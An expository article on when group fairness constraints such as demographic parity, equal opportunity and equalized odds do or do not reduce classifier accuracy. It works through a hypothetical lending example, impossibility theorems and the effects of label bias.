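# When Fairness and Accuracy Do Not Conflict in Classification

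## Accuracy, fairness and the argument that one costs the other

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use such rules, often learned by a computer from past records, to help decide who gets credit, a job interview, bail or extra care. They want correct predictions, and many also want, or are legally required to make, predictions that are fair to social groups such as races or sexes. Many researchers in algorithmic fairness hold that these aims conflict, so that making a classifier fair to groups causes it to make more mistakes. This conflict is usually called the fairness-accuracy trade-off.

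The main argument for the trade-off is short and mathematically sound, but its conclusion is narrower than people often claim. Under some conditions a fairness rule does not reduce accuracy, and under others it makes the classifier more accurate.

### Predicting who will repay

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, with 600 in an advantaged group A and 400 in a disadvantaged group B, so B's share of the population, r, is 0.4. Each applicant has a true label Y, which is 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would default. The lender sees each applicant's group and some features x, such as income and past debts, and makes a prediction Ŷ, where 1 means a loan. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is 1, which is 67.5% in A and 45% in B.

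Features seldom settle whether a person will repay. They give a probability:

s(x) = P(Y = 1 | features x, group)

Suppose the features split each group into stronger and weaker applicants. Group A has 450 stronger applicants with s(x) = 0.8 and 150 weaker ones with s(x) = 0.3. Group B has 200 stronger applicants, also with s(x) = 0.8, and 200 weaker ones with s(x) = 0.1.

Accepting a person is a mistake with probability 1 − s(x), and refusing that person is a mistake with probability s(x). Among rules that use the same features, the one with the fewest expected errors therefore accepts a person when s(x) is at least one half. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier. The threshold moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) gives the general form, which replaces one half with a cost parameter c. Setting c = 1/2 gives the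 rule that maximizes accuracy.

In the example the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts every stronger applicant and refuses every weaker one, with these expected results:

| | Would repay, accepted | Would repay, refused | Would default, accepted | Would default, refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 45 | 90 | 105 | 600 |
| Group B | 160 | 20 | 40 | 180 | 400 |

The mistakes are the 65 refusals of people who would repay and the 130 loans to people who would default. That makes 195 errors in 1,000, or 19.5%.

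No real lender knows s(x). It has a sample of n past cases with recorded labels, and it usually picks the model that does best on them. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). In its simplest form it chooses, from some family of models h, the one that minimizes

(1/n) · (number of cases i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ)

In practice, empirical risk minimization (ERM) often minimizes a smoother loss instead of the number of errors. It comes close to the Bayes-optimal classifier when the sample is large, the family of models is rich enough, and both the sample and its labels match the population the lender cares about.

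### Three group fairness rules

Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that fairness has no universal definition. Meeting several definitions at once typically involves its own trade-offs. Three rules that compare groups matter most here.

Demographic parity asks that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

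Equal opportunity makes the same demand only for people whose label is positive. In lending, those who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates, so that people who would default also have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and y = 1

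Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They object that a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Parity also rules out the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y whenever base rates differ, while equalized odds always permits it.

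In the lender's table, the classifier accepts 75% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. It satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts 88.9% of the people who would repay in each group (360 of 405 in A and 160 of 180 in B), though the numbers were picked to make this hold. It fails equalized odds because its false positive rate is 46.2% in A (90 of 195) and 18.2% in B (40 of 220).

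### The best of a subset

Write err(h) for the probability that classifier h gets a random member of the population wrong. Let H be the set of all classifiers, including ones that decide some cases by lot, and let F be the part of H that meets the chosen fairness rule. The price of fairness is

price = min over h in F of err(h) − min over h in H of err(h)

Every classifier in F is also in H, so the best classifier in F cannot be more accurate than the best in H. The loss in accuracy from restricting the choice to F is therefore never negative. This standard argument needs no assumption about the groups, the features or the fairness rule.

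Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extend this argument to degrees of fairness. Raising the required level of fairness can rule out classifiers but never adds any, so the best achievable accuracy can only stay the same or fall. They also show that, for plain accuracy, each decision the fairness rule reverses adds |2s(x) − 1| to the expected number of errors, where s(x) is the probability of a positive outcome. This amount is zero when s(x) = 0.5 and almost one when the person's outcome is nearly certain.

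The lender can reach demographic parity with the fewest added errors by accepting 100 of the 200 weaker applicants in B. Each acceptance adds 0.8 errors on average, for a total of 80. Refusing 150 of the stronger applicants in A would add 0.6 each, for a total of 90. Accepting the applicants in B raises the error rate by 8 percentage points, from 19.5% to 27.5%. The lender then gives loans to people in B with a 10% chance of repaying and refuses people in A with a 30% chance.

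Equalized odds lowers accuracy by about 6.2 points. The lender cannot lower the false positive rate in A without refusing people who would repay, so the solution that loses the least accuracy is to raise the rate in B to match. To do this, the lender has to accept about 70 of B's weaker applicants by lot and turn away about 9 of the stronger ones. Equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy, because the Bayes-optimal classifier already satisfies it.

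Better prediction does not always reduce the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint. If the lender could foresee every repayment, it could satisfy equalized odds without losing accuracy, but demographic parity would still force it to change some correct decisions. It would lose the least accuracy by changing them in the smaller group, here B. The loss would be r times the difference in base rates, or 0.4 × 22.5 = 9 points, which is more than the lender loses with its imperfect features.

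### From "never negative" to "always a cost"

Several influential papers from 2017 went further than the subset argument. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) wrote that demanding fairness "will always come at a cost of reduced predictive accuracy". They cited four earlier papers for this, including *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), which is worded more carefully.

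Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied pretrial release, where a judge or an algorithm detains defendants who seem likely to commit a violent crime. They measured success as crimes prevented minus a fixed cost for each detention. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule has a separate threshold for each race. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues later obtained group-specific thresholds for equal opportunity too. Since the constrained and unconstrained rules "generally differ", Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints reduce their measure of success, and they find in data from Broward County, Florida, that the reduction can be large. But "generally" allows for cases in which the thresholds coincide, so their result does not prove that fairness constraints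 always reduce it.

The stronger reading nevertheless became common. Cooper and Abrams (2021) found in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that researchers in this field normally treat the trade-off as "inherent" or "unavoidable".

Researchers usually plot the best accuracy reached at each level of fairness as a trade-off curve. Berk and colleagues traced such curves by training models to minimize prediction error plus λ times a penalty for unfairness. At λ = 0, the model ignores fairness. As λ grows, the model becomes fairer but less accurate, until it predicts the same value for everybody, which is perfectly fair by their measures but useless. Each λ yields one point on the curve. For the lender and demographic parity, the curve starts at 80.5% accuracy with a 25-point gap in acceptance rates. Accuracy falls by 0.32 points for each point by which the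 lender narrows the gap, and reaches 72.5% when the gap is closed. The Pareto frontier consists of the points where neither accuracy nor fairness can improve without worsening the other.

The curves that Berk and colleagues drew for six datasets fit poorly with "always", at least if it refers to losses of accuracy that matter. On two of the datasets, one of Florida defendants and one of Taiwanese credit card customers, they could remove some unfairness between individuals with almost no increase in error before the error rose steeply. Their measure of severity, which they also call the Price of Fairness, is the error under the constraint divided by the error without it. It is at least 1, and a value of exactly 1 means that the constraint adds no error, so their definition allows a case that "always" rules out.

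From 2019, researchers increasingly challenged the general claim that fairness and accuracy conflict. That year, *Unlocking Fairness*, by Wick, Panda and Tristan, reported simulations in which the two rose together. In 2026, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, by Smith, Harvey and colleagues, described an emerging strain of research on cases without a trade-off.

### What the argument leaves open

None of these challenges refutes the subset argument. They rely on four possibilities it leaves open, discussed in turn below: requiring fairness may not reduce accuracy at all, the labels may be wrong, the training data may be wrong, and the model in use may be far from the best one.

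A fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy when the Bayes-optimal classifier already lies in F, as it does for the lender under equal opportunity. The same holds for approximate fairness. Menon and Williamson show that a constraint does not reduce accuracy if it requires no more fairness than the unconstrained optimum already achieves. We cannot determine from the algebra how often real populations come near this condition.

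The argument also assumes that err(h) counts disagreements with the true label Y, but a lender has only a recorded label, Y′. If past loan officers marked creditworthy people in group B as bad risks, Y′ differs from Y more often in B than in A. The subset argument then applies to error measured against Y′. It shows that a fair classifier agrees with the loan officers' records no better than the best unconstrained one does, but not which of the two better predicts repayment.

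Even when every recorded label is correct, the sample may not represent the population where the lender will use the model. It may leave out many of the people in group B who repaid, or contain groups A and B in different proportions from the population. ERM finds the model with the lowest error on the sample, so a fairness constraint cannot lower that error. The constraint can still lower the error on the population if it happens to push the model towards the one ERM would have chosen from a representative sample.

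Finally, the price compares the best fair classifier with the best classifier of all, and organizations rarely run either. Suppose the model in use has error err(h). Replacing it with the best fair classifier changes the error by

price − [err(h) − min over H of err]

The change improves accuracy whenever the model's gap from the optimum is larger than the accuracy lost to the constraint. In the example above, a lender with an error rate of 30% could adopt demographic parity and still cut that rate by 2.5 percentage points, though it could cut it further without the constraint.

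Smith and colleagues document a shortfall of this kind in a related problem, valuing homes for property tax in the United States. The task is regression rather than classification because the output is a price, and unfairness means that owners of cheaper homes pay too large a share of their homes' value in tax. Many assessors work with sparse data and simple methods. Smith and colleagues simulated assessment models using 26 million sales from 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties, and added more property characteristics to them. Accuracy improved in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. They leave open whether better models would eventually reach a frontier where the two conflict.

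## When the most accurate classifier already meets the fairness rule

The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts everyone whose s(x) is at least one half, so each of the three fairness rules has an exact condition under which that classifier already satisfies it and the price is zero:

| Rule | What must be equal in groups A and B |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all members who have s(x) ≥ 1/2 |
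| Equal opportunity | The share of people with a positive label who have s(x) ≥ 1/2 |
| Equalized odds | The same share as for equal opportunity, and also the share of people with a negative label who have s(x) ≥ 1/2 |

If s(x) is exactly one half for some people, several classifiers tie for the fewest errors, and the fairness rule does not reduce accuracy if any of them satisfies it. Base rates do not appear in the table, but they affect whether its conditions can hold, especially for demographic parity.

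### Demographic parity

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, the published version of their 2017 paper, relate the accuracy lost to a fairness rule to how closely a person's chance of a positive label tracks their chance of belonging to one of the groups. They treat a classifier's decisions as guesses about group membership. Suppose an outsider who sees the lender's decisions guesses that everyone accepted is in A and everyone refused is in B. The outsider is wrong about 25% of A and 50% of B, which averages 37.5%. The gap in acceptance rates equals one minus twice this average, here 25 points. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly when the average is 50%, which means the decisions are no help in guessing anyone's group.

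In the simplest case, the features are statistically independent of the group and the classifier does not see the group itself, so every classifier satisfies parity, including the most accurate one. When the features reveal something about the group, the loss of accuracy from requiring parity depends on how much the likely positives overlap with the likely members of one group. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when the feature is above 0, and a person belongs to the first group when it is above t. At t = 0, the label and the group coincide, and any increase in fairness reduces accuracy. As t rises, fewer of the people with positive labels belong to the first group, and the most accurate classifier meets increasingly strict fairness requirements.

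Independence between the true label and the group is a different condition, equivalent to equal base rates. Under this condition, requiring parity does not reduce accuracy if prediction is perfect, because the classifier accepts exactly the people whose label is positive, and they make up the same share of each group. If prediction is imperfect, requiring parity can still reduce accuracy, as an example below shows.

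Unequal base rates put a floor under the errors of any classifier that satisfies parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that

err_A(h) + err_B(h) ≥ |p_A − p_B|

where err_A and err_B are the error rates within the two groups and p_A and p_B are their base rates. The proof is short. A classifier that accepts a share a of a group with base rate p must get at least |p − a| of that group wrong, because even if it picks people as well as possible, the number it accepts does not match the number of positives. Under parity, a is the same in both groups. The distance from p_A to a plus the distance from a to p_B is at least the distance from p_A to p_B, which gives the bound.

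If groups A and B are the same size and have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, their error rates under parity sum to at least 0.2, so the overall error, which is their average, is at least 0.1. This is true even if the features determine every label, in which case parity lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 90%. A lender with perfect foresight could reach that minimum error by accepting 40% of each group. Out of every 100 people in each group, it would refuse 10 in A who would repay and accept 10 in B who would default. Any other common acceptance rate between 30% and 50% could give the same overall error, but at least one group would always have an error rate of 0.1 or more.

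The bound gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If B were only a tenth of the population, the same lender would make the fewest errors by keeping its decisions for A unchanged and accepting 50% of B. Its overall error would be 2%, but its error in B would be 20%. Zhao and Gordon also note that overall error can be small while a minority group's error is large. They show that approximate parity reduces the conflict without removing it. By the same reasoning as above, if the rule tolerates a gap of ε in acceptance rates, the bound falls from |p_A − p_B| to |p_A − p_B| − ε.

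The result limits the total error of a fair classifier, not the accuracy lost by requiring fairness. Suppose half of group A has s(x) = 0.9 and half has 0.3, while half of group B has 0.7 and half has 0.1. The base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, but the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts half of each group, so it satisfies parity with no loss of accuracy. Its error rate is 20% in both groups, and the sum of 40% is above the 20% minimum set by the result. Unequal base rates guarantee a loss of accuracy only when the Bayes-optimal classifier's two error rates sum to less than the gap in base rates. When they sum to more, parity may or may not reduce accuracy. The lender's error rates of 22.5% and 15% sum to 37.5%, which exceeds its gap of 22.5 points, yet parity still lowers its accuracy by 8 points.

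One way to avoid the conflict is to choose a fairness rule that allows perfect prediction. Zhao and Gordon discuss accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes, a perfect predictor satisfies this rule even when base rates differ. The same is true of equal opportunity and equalized odds.

### Equal opportunity when labels are uncertain

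A perfect predictor accepts every positive in both groups, so it always satisfies equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues used this as part of their case for the rule. The guarantee requires the features and the group to determine the label, so that s(x) is always 0 or 1, a strong assumption that Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) state explicitly in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*. The guarantee no longer holds if two applicants can look identical on paper but one repays and the other defaults.

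*Consider the Alternatives* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) describes a minimal case in which the only thing known about each person is their group. In one group 80% of people have a positive label, and in the other 20% do. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone in the first group and no one in the second, and is right 80% of the time. Under equal opportunity, it must accept both groups at the same rate because it has no other information, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

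Better features do not necessarily prevent this kind of collapse. Pinzón and colleagues call a classifier's accuracy trivial if accepting everyone or refusing everyone would be at least as accurate. In one of their examples, the groups are again equal in size. Half of group A has s(x) = 0.75 and half has 0.8. In group B, a quarter has 0.75 and three quarters have 0.45. The Bayes-optimal classifier refuses only the people in B with 0.45 and is right 68.75% of the time. It accepts every positive in A but only 36% of the positives in B.

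Accepting the people the classifier refused closes this gap with the least loss of accuracy. Each of them has an s(x) just under one half, so accepting one adds only 0.1 expected errors, whereas refusing someone in A adds at least 0.5. But the gap closes completely only when the classifier accepts everyone, and a lender would do just as well without it. Accuracy then falls by a modest 3.75 points to 65%, the share of positives in the population.

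Pinzón and colleagues prove that such populations exist for any set of features with at least two possible values. In their construction, everyone in one group is more likely than not to be positive, while the other group contains some people whose probability of being positive is above one half and some whose probability is below it. In one population they generated, 77% of people are in the first group, with s(x) = 0.89. The second group consists of 13% of the population with s(x) = 0.27 and 10% with s(x) = 0.86. Equal opportunity reduces the best possible accuracy from about 87% to about 81%, which is again the accuracy of accepting everyone.

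Pinzón and colleagues also show that if each group contains some people with s(x) above one half and some below, at least one classifier satisfies equal opportunity and beats both constant rules. If refusing everyone is the better constant rule, a classifier can improve on it by accepting a few randomly chosen people from those above one half in each group, in numbers that give A and B the same share of positives accepted. Each of these acceptances improves accuracy. If accepting everyone is the better constant rule, the same argument works in reverse with a few refusals. Most populations of practical interest probably meet this condition, but it only ensures that a fair classifier can beat the constant rules, which is much weaker than achieving fairness with no loss of accuracy. Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether populations where no fair classifier beats the constant rules must themselves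 be unfair in some sense.

Equalized odds has the same problems and also requires equal false positive rates across groups. Deciding some cases at random widens the range of false positive and true positive rates that a classifier can reach in each group. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) therefore recommends randomized predictions, which can always satisfy equalized odds exactly with enough data, though usually with some loss of accuracy.

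### Equal base rates are not enough

The trade-off can remain even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose A and B are the same size and half of each group would repay. In A, half the members have s(x) = 0.9 and half have 0.1. In B, 60% have s(x) = 0.7 and 40% have 0.2.

The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts 50% of A and 60% of B, so it fails demographic parity. It accepts 90% of the people who would repay in A and 84% of those in B, so it fails equal opportunity. Its false positive rates are 10% and 36%, so it fails equalized odds by a wide margin. The best classifier under each rule does as follows:

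| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 26% | 18% | – |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 30% | 20% | 2 |
| Equal opportunity | 12.7% | 26% | 19.3% | 1.3 |
| Equalized odds | 26% | 26% | 26% | 8 |

Equalized odds reduces accuracy here because, whenever base rates are equal, two groups with the same false positive and true positive rates must also have the same overall error rate. No classifier can get the error rate in B below 26%, so the lender has to make its decisions in A worse until the error rate there matches B's.

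### Separability

The groups in this example differ in how much the features reveal. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, call this property separability and measure it with Chernoff information, a quantity from information theory. For one group, let P₀(x) be the distribution of the features among people with a negative label and P₁(x) the distribution among people with a positive label. The Chernoff information is

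C = − min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u

with an integral in place of the sum when x is continuous. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 for every u and C is zero, because the features say nothing about the label. The less the distributions overlap, the larger C becomes. In a group with a base rate of one half, the Bayes-optimal error rate is at most ½e^(−C), so a larger C means a lower ceiling on the error.

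Their Theorem 1 assumes that half of each group has a positive label and allows a different rule for each group. If C is the same in A and B, the Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies their version of equal opportunity and there is no trade-off; if C is lower in B, the Bayes-optimal classifier violates it. Dutta and colleagues then consider classifiers that accept a person when the ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x) is high enough, a family that includes the most accurate ones. Any such classifier that restores equality is, by their measure, less accurate than the optimum in at least one group.

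The theorem compares exponents that bound the error rates, not the rates themselves, so equal separability does not ensure exact equal opportunity. In the example above, if the two values of s(x) in group A become 0.747 and 0.253 and B stays the same, both groups have a Chernoff information of about 0.14, but the Bayes-optimal classifier misses 25% of the positives in A and 16% in B. Equal separability works better as a rough guide than as a replacement for the exact condition in the table at the start.

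Dutta and colleagues give an example where the guide works well. Each person has an exam score, and half of each group has a positive label. Scores for each label within a group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, the mean is 1 for people with a negative label and 4 for people with a positive label. In group A, the means are 0 and 4. For these distributions, C is the squared distance between the means divided by 8, which gives 9/8 in B and 2 in A.

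The best threshold in each group lies halfway between the means, at 2.5 in B and 2 in A. (The paper prints 1.5 for B, apparently by mistake.) The classifier therefore accepts exactly half of each group, so demographic parity requires no loss of accuracy. But it misses 6.7% of the positives in B and only 2.3% in A, which violates equal opportunity.

Positives have the same scores in both groups, so equal opportunity requires a common threshold. The lender can choose where to put it:

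| Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Positives missed in A | Positives missed in B | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 2.32 | 2.32 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 4.9% |

The overall figures assume groups of equal size. Moving B's threshold down to 2 equalizes the miss rates but raises B's false positive rate from 6.7% to 15.9%, so B's error rate rises to about 9.1%. Dutta and colleagues use this option in their example because it leaves A's decisions unchanged, and people often see deliberately lowering the advantaged group's accuracy as active harm. Moving A's threshold up to 2.5 instead keeps B's accuracy the same but lowers A's. Moving both thresholds to about 2.32 makes decisions slightly less accurate in both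 groups, but it raises the overall error rate the least, by about 0.4 percentage points.

Dutta and colleagues attribute lower separability in disadvantaged groups to noisier features, which they trace to historic differences in opportunity and representation. That is plausible in many settings, but the theorem would also hold if one group's outcomes were harder to predict for some other reason. They also argue for measuring accuracy against ideal, unbiased data and for collecting more informative features about group B.

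In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2022) also trace the conflict to the inputs. They measure unfairness by how much accuracy differs between groups, and find that caring about fairness changes which algorithms are optimal only when the inputs fail a balance condition.

### Conflicts among fairness rules

Equal base rates and perfect prediction also appear in two well-known impossibility theorems. These theorems concern conflicts between one fairness rule and another, though they are easy to mistake for results about accuracy.

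Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three requirements for scores that estimate each person's probability of being positive. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people with a negative label. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can meet all three requirements only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

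Their argument comes down to one equation. Let x̄ be the average score of the negatives and ȳ the average score of the positives, which the two balance requirements make the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p, so

(1 − p) · x̄ + p · ȳ = p

If the groups have different base rates, this gives two different lines, which cross only at x̄ = 0 and ȳ = 1. At that point every negative has a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same, so there are many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version: all three requirements can be nearly met only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

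Equal base rates make the three requirements in this theorem compatible, but they do not guarantee that a classifier can meet them without losing accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues show compatibility by giving everyone the same score, the common base rate. This meets all three requirements but is useless for deciding between applicants. More informative scores may also meet them, but the theorem does not establish how accurate those scores can be.

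Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, obtained a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. If PPV is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

When PPV is the same in both groups, a condition called predictive parity, but base rates differ, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same except in extreme cases such as perfect prediction. For the lender from the previous section, 80% of the people it accepts in each group repay, and it refuses 11.1% of those who would have repaid. With base rates of 67.5% and 45%, the formula gives false positive rates of 46.2% and 18.2%, which match the lender's table. The lender could not have equalized these rates without giving up predictive parity or equal opportunity. Yet satisfying equal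 opportunity does not reduce its accuracy, even though its groups have different base rates and its predictions are far from perfect.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues later showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with only one constraint on error rates, such as equal false negative rates.

Chouldechova wrote in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differ, the tool could not have satisfied predictive parity and also had equal error rates. Both sides' statistics could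 be right, but neither set shows whether a fairer tool would have been less accurate.

### How often to expect a price of zero

The exact conditions are unlikely to hold in most real data. Each requires two quantities to be equal, and nothing about how people's features and outcomes arise ensures that equality. Perfect prediction would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it isn't possible in lending, hiring or bail, which all involve guesses about future behaviour. Dutta and colleagues describe unequal separability as more common in practice. This seems reasonable, though they offer no survey of datasets to support it.

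Chouldechova's sample from Broward County has 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, so about 40% are white. A classifier that perfectly predicted who would reoffend would still have to change its decisions for 12% of the white defendants to reach demographic parity, which would lower its accuracy by about 4.8 percentage points. It would satisfy equal opportunity without losing any accuracy. For a real tool with imperfect predictions, the base rates alone do not determine how much accuracy either rule would sacrifice. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity is hard to justify for predicting reoffending and better suited to employment or admissions.

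If the most accurate classifier narrowly misses parity, however, correcting it loses little accuracy. Suppose the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts the two groups at rates that differ by g. Changing its decisions for a share g of the smaller group is enough to reach parity, and each changed decision adds at most one error. Reaching parity therefore lowers accuracy by at most g times the smaller group's share of the population. With a gap of 2 percentage points and a 30% minority, the loss is at most 0.6 percentage points.

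Real fairness requirements also tend to allow some difference between groups, so the most accurate classifier can meet them without an exact coincidence. Menon and Williamson connect one common measure to the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the lower acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. A classifier that accepts 50% of one group and 42% of the other already satisfies this rule. The lender accepts 75% of A and 50% of B, so it would have to accept another 40 people in B, which would lower accuracy by 3.2 points instead of the 8 that exact parity requires. In the exam example, the most accurate thresholds miss 6.7% of positives in one group and 2.3% in the other, so a version of equal opportunity that tolerates a five-point difference would not reduce accuracy.

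## When accuracy is measured against biased labels

The conditions under which fairness does not reduce accuracy all concern the true label Y. Under label bias, the recorded label Y′ differs from Y in a way that depends on the group. A lender usually tests its classifier on past cases held out from its training data, and these have the same bias. A classifier that reproduces the bias can therefore score better than one that does not.

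Suppose loan officers marked a share η of the people in group B who would repay as bad risks, whatever their features, and recorded everyone else correctly. In group B, the probability of a positive record becomes

s′(x) = (1 − η) · s(x)

while in group A it stays at s(x). If η is 0.4, the stronger applicants in B, who have s(x) = 0.8, have s′(x) = 0.48. This is just below one half, so the classifier that agrees best with the records refuses everyone in B. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts the stronger applicants in both groups. Their errors compare as follows:

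| Classifier | Error against the records | Error against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts stronger applicants in A, nobody in B | 24.3% | 31.5% |
| Accepts stronger applicants in both groups | 25.1% | 19.5% |

Refusing all of B is 0.8 percentage points more accurate when measured against the records, but 12 points less accurate against who would actually repay. A larger sample would not expose the mistake, because the same share of its records would be wrong.

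This reversal occurs exactly when s(x) and s′(x) fall on opposite sides of one half. Accepting a person instead of refusing them changes the expected number of true errors by 1 − 2s(x) and the expected number of disagreements with the records by 1 − 2s′(x), so under that condition the two changes have opposite signs. Label bias can therefore be severe without changing which classifier looks best, if it doesn't move s′(x) across one half. At η = 0.3, for example, the stronger applicants in B still have s′(x) = 0.56, so the lender would still accept them.

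At η = 0.4, requiring equal opportunity would make the lender return to the better classifier, even if it measured equal opportunity on the biased records. The repayers in B whom the officers recorded correctly are a random 60% of all repayers in B, so the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts 88.9% of them, the same share as in A. The lender would think the rule had lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, when the rule had raised it by 12 points. Recovery theorems give the general conditions under which this works.

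### Two assumptions about the truth

The lender can compute only the first column of that table. To draw any conclusion about the second, it has to make an assumption about how the records relate to the truth. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) introduced a vocabulary for such assumptions.

They distinguish three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about and a distance that correctly reflects how alike two people are for the task. The observed space contains measurements of those qualities, and the decision space contains the outcomes. For example, a college might want students with grit but have only applicants' answers to a survey about it. An employer who wants to know how well applicants understand a job may have to rely on their years of experience.

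Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. An algorithm works from the observed space, and they prove that it can guarantee this kind of fairness only if measurement preserves the distances between people, up to some small error. They call the assumption that it does "what you see is what you get". The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities in the construct space, so any large gap between them in the observed space comes from measurement. Friedler and colleagues argue that building non-discriminatory algorithms requires this second assumption, and that almost all proposed methods rely on one or the other without stating it.

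Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use simpler, exact versions. For a single label, "we're all equal" means that Y is independent of the group, and "what you see is what you get" means that Y′ = Y. In their example, police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Recorded reoffending will then be higher in that group, and a model trained on the records will probably learn to discriminate. If the groups in fact reoffend equally often, the resulting longer sentences have little justification.

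The choice of assumption affects which fairness rule makes sense. If the records are accurate, error rates computed from them are the real error rates, so equal opportunity works as intended. If the groups have the same distribution of true labels, those labels can't explain a gap in acceptance rates, which is an argument for demographic parity.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other whenever recorded labels differ between groups. In the Broward County data, black defendants have the higher recorded rate of reoffending, so at most one of the assumptions can hold. They could both be false, for example if police arrest black people more often for the same conduct and true reoffending rates also differ, but by less than the recorded rates. The recorded labels alone cannot show which assumption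 holds, if either does, because nobody has measured Y.

### Simulating the true labels

Wick and colleagues simulated the missing labels. In their data, each person has features, a group, a true label and a biased label. A probabilistic model generates the biased label from the other three, with a parameter that controls how often bias occurs. They generated some datasets from scratch. For others, they used the COMPAS data from Broward County, treated the recorded two-year reoffending labels as true, and generated biased labels from them.

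The researchers do not believe the COMPAS labels are true. The label covers only two years and treats every crime as if the police had caught it. The data come from 2013 and 2014 in a single county with its own pattern of policing. They include only people who received a score at a particular stage of the legal process. Any of these selections could create a misleading link between race and reoffending. This hardly matters for the simulation, because any label can stand in for the truth there, but it matters more for the many studies that report accuracy on COMPAS as if it were accuracy in predicting crime.

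Wick and colleagues compared six classifiers:

| Classifier | Training labels | How it pursues parity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Biased | It doesn't |
| Ideal | True | It doesn't |
| Random | Guesses at the rate of biased positives | It doesn't |
| Penalty on training data | Biased | Penalizes a gap between groups among the labelled cases |
| Reweighing | Biased | Gives training cases different weights |
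| Penalty on unlabelled data | Biased | Penalizes a gap between groups among unlabelled people |

The last of these is their own method. It minimizes

− Σ log p(yᵢ′ | xᵢ) + λ · (p̄_A − p̄_B)²

The sum runs over the labelled cases and rewards the model for giving their recorded labels a high probability. In the second term, p̄_A and p̄_B are the average predicted probabilities of a positive label among unlabelled members of each group, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty needs no labels because demographic parity depends only on predictions.

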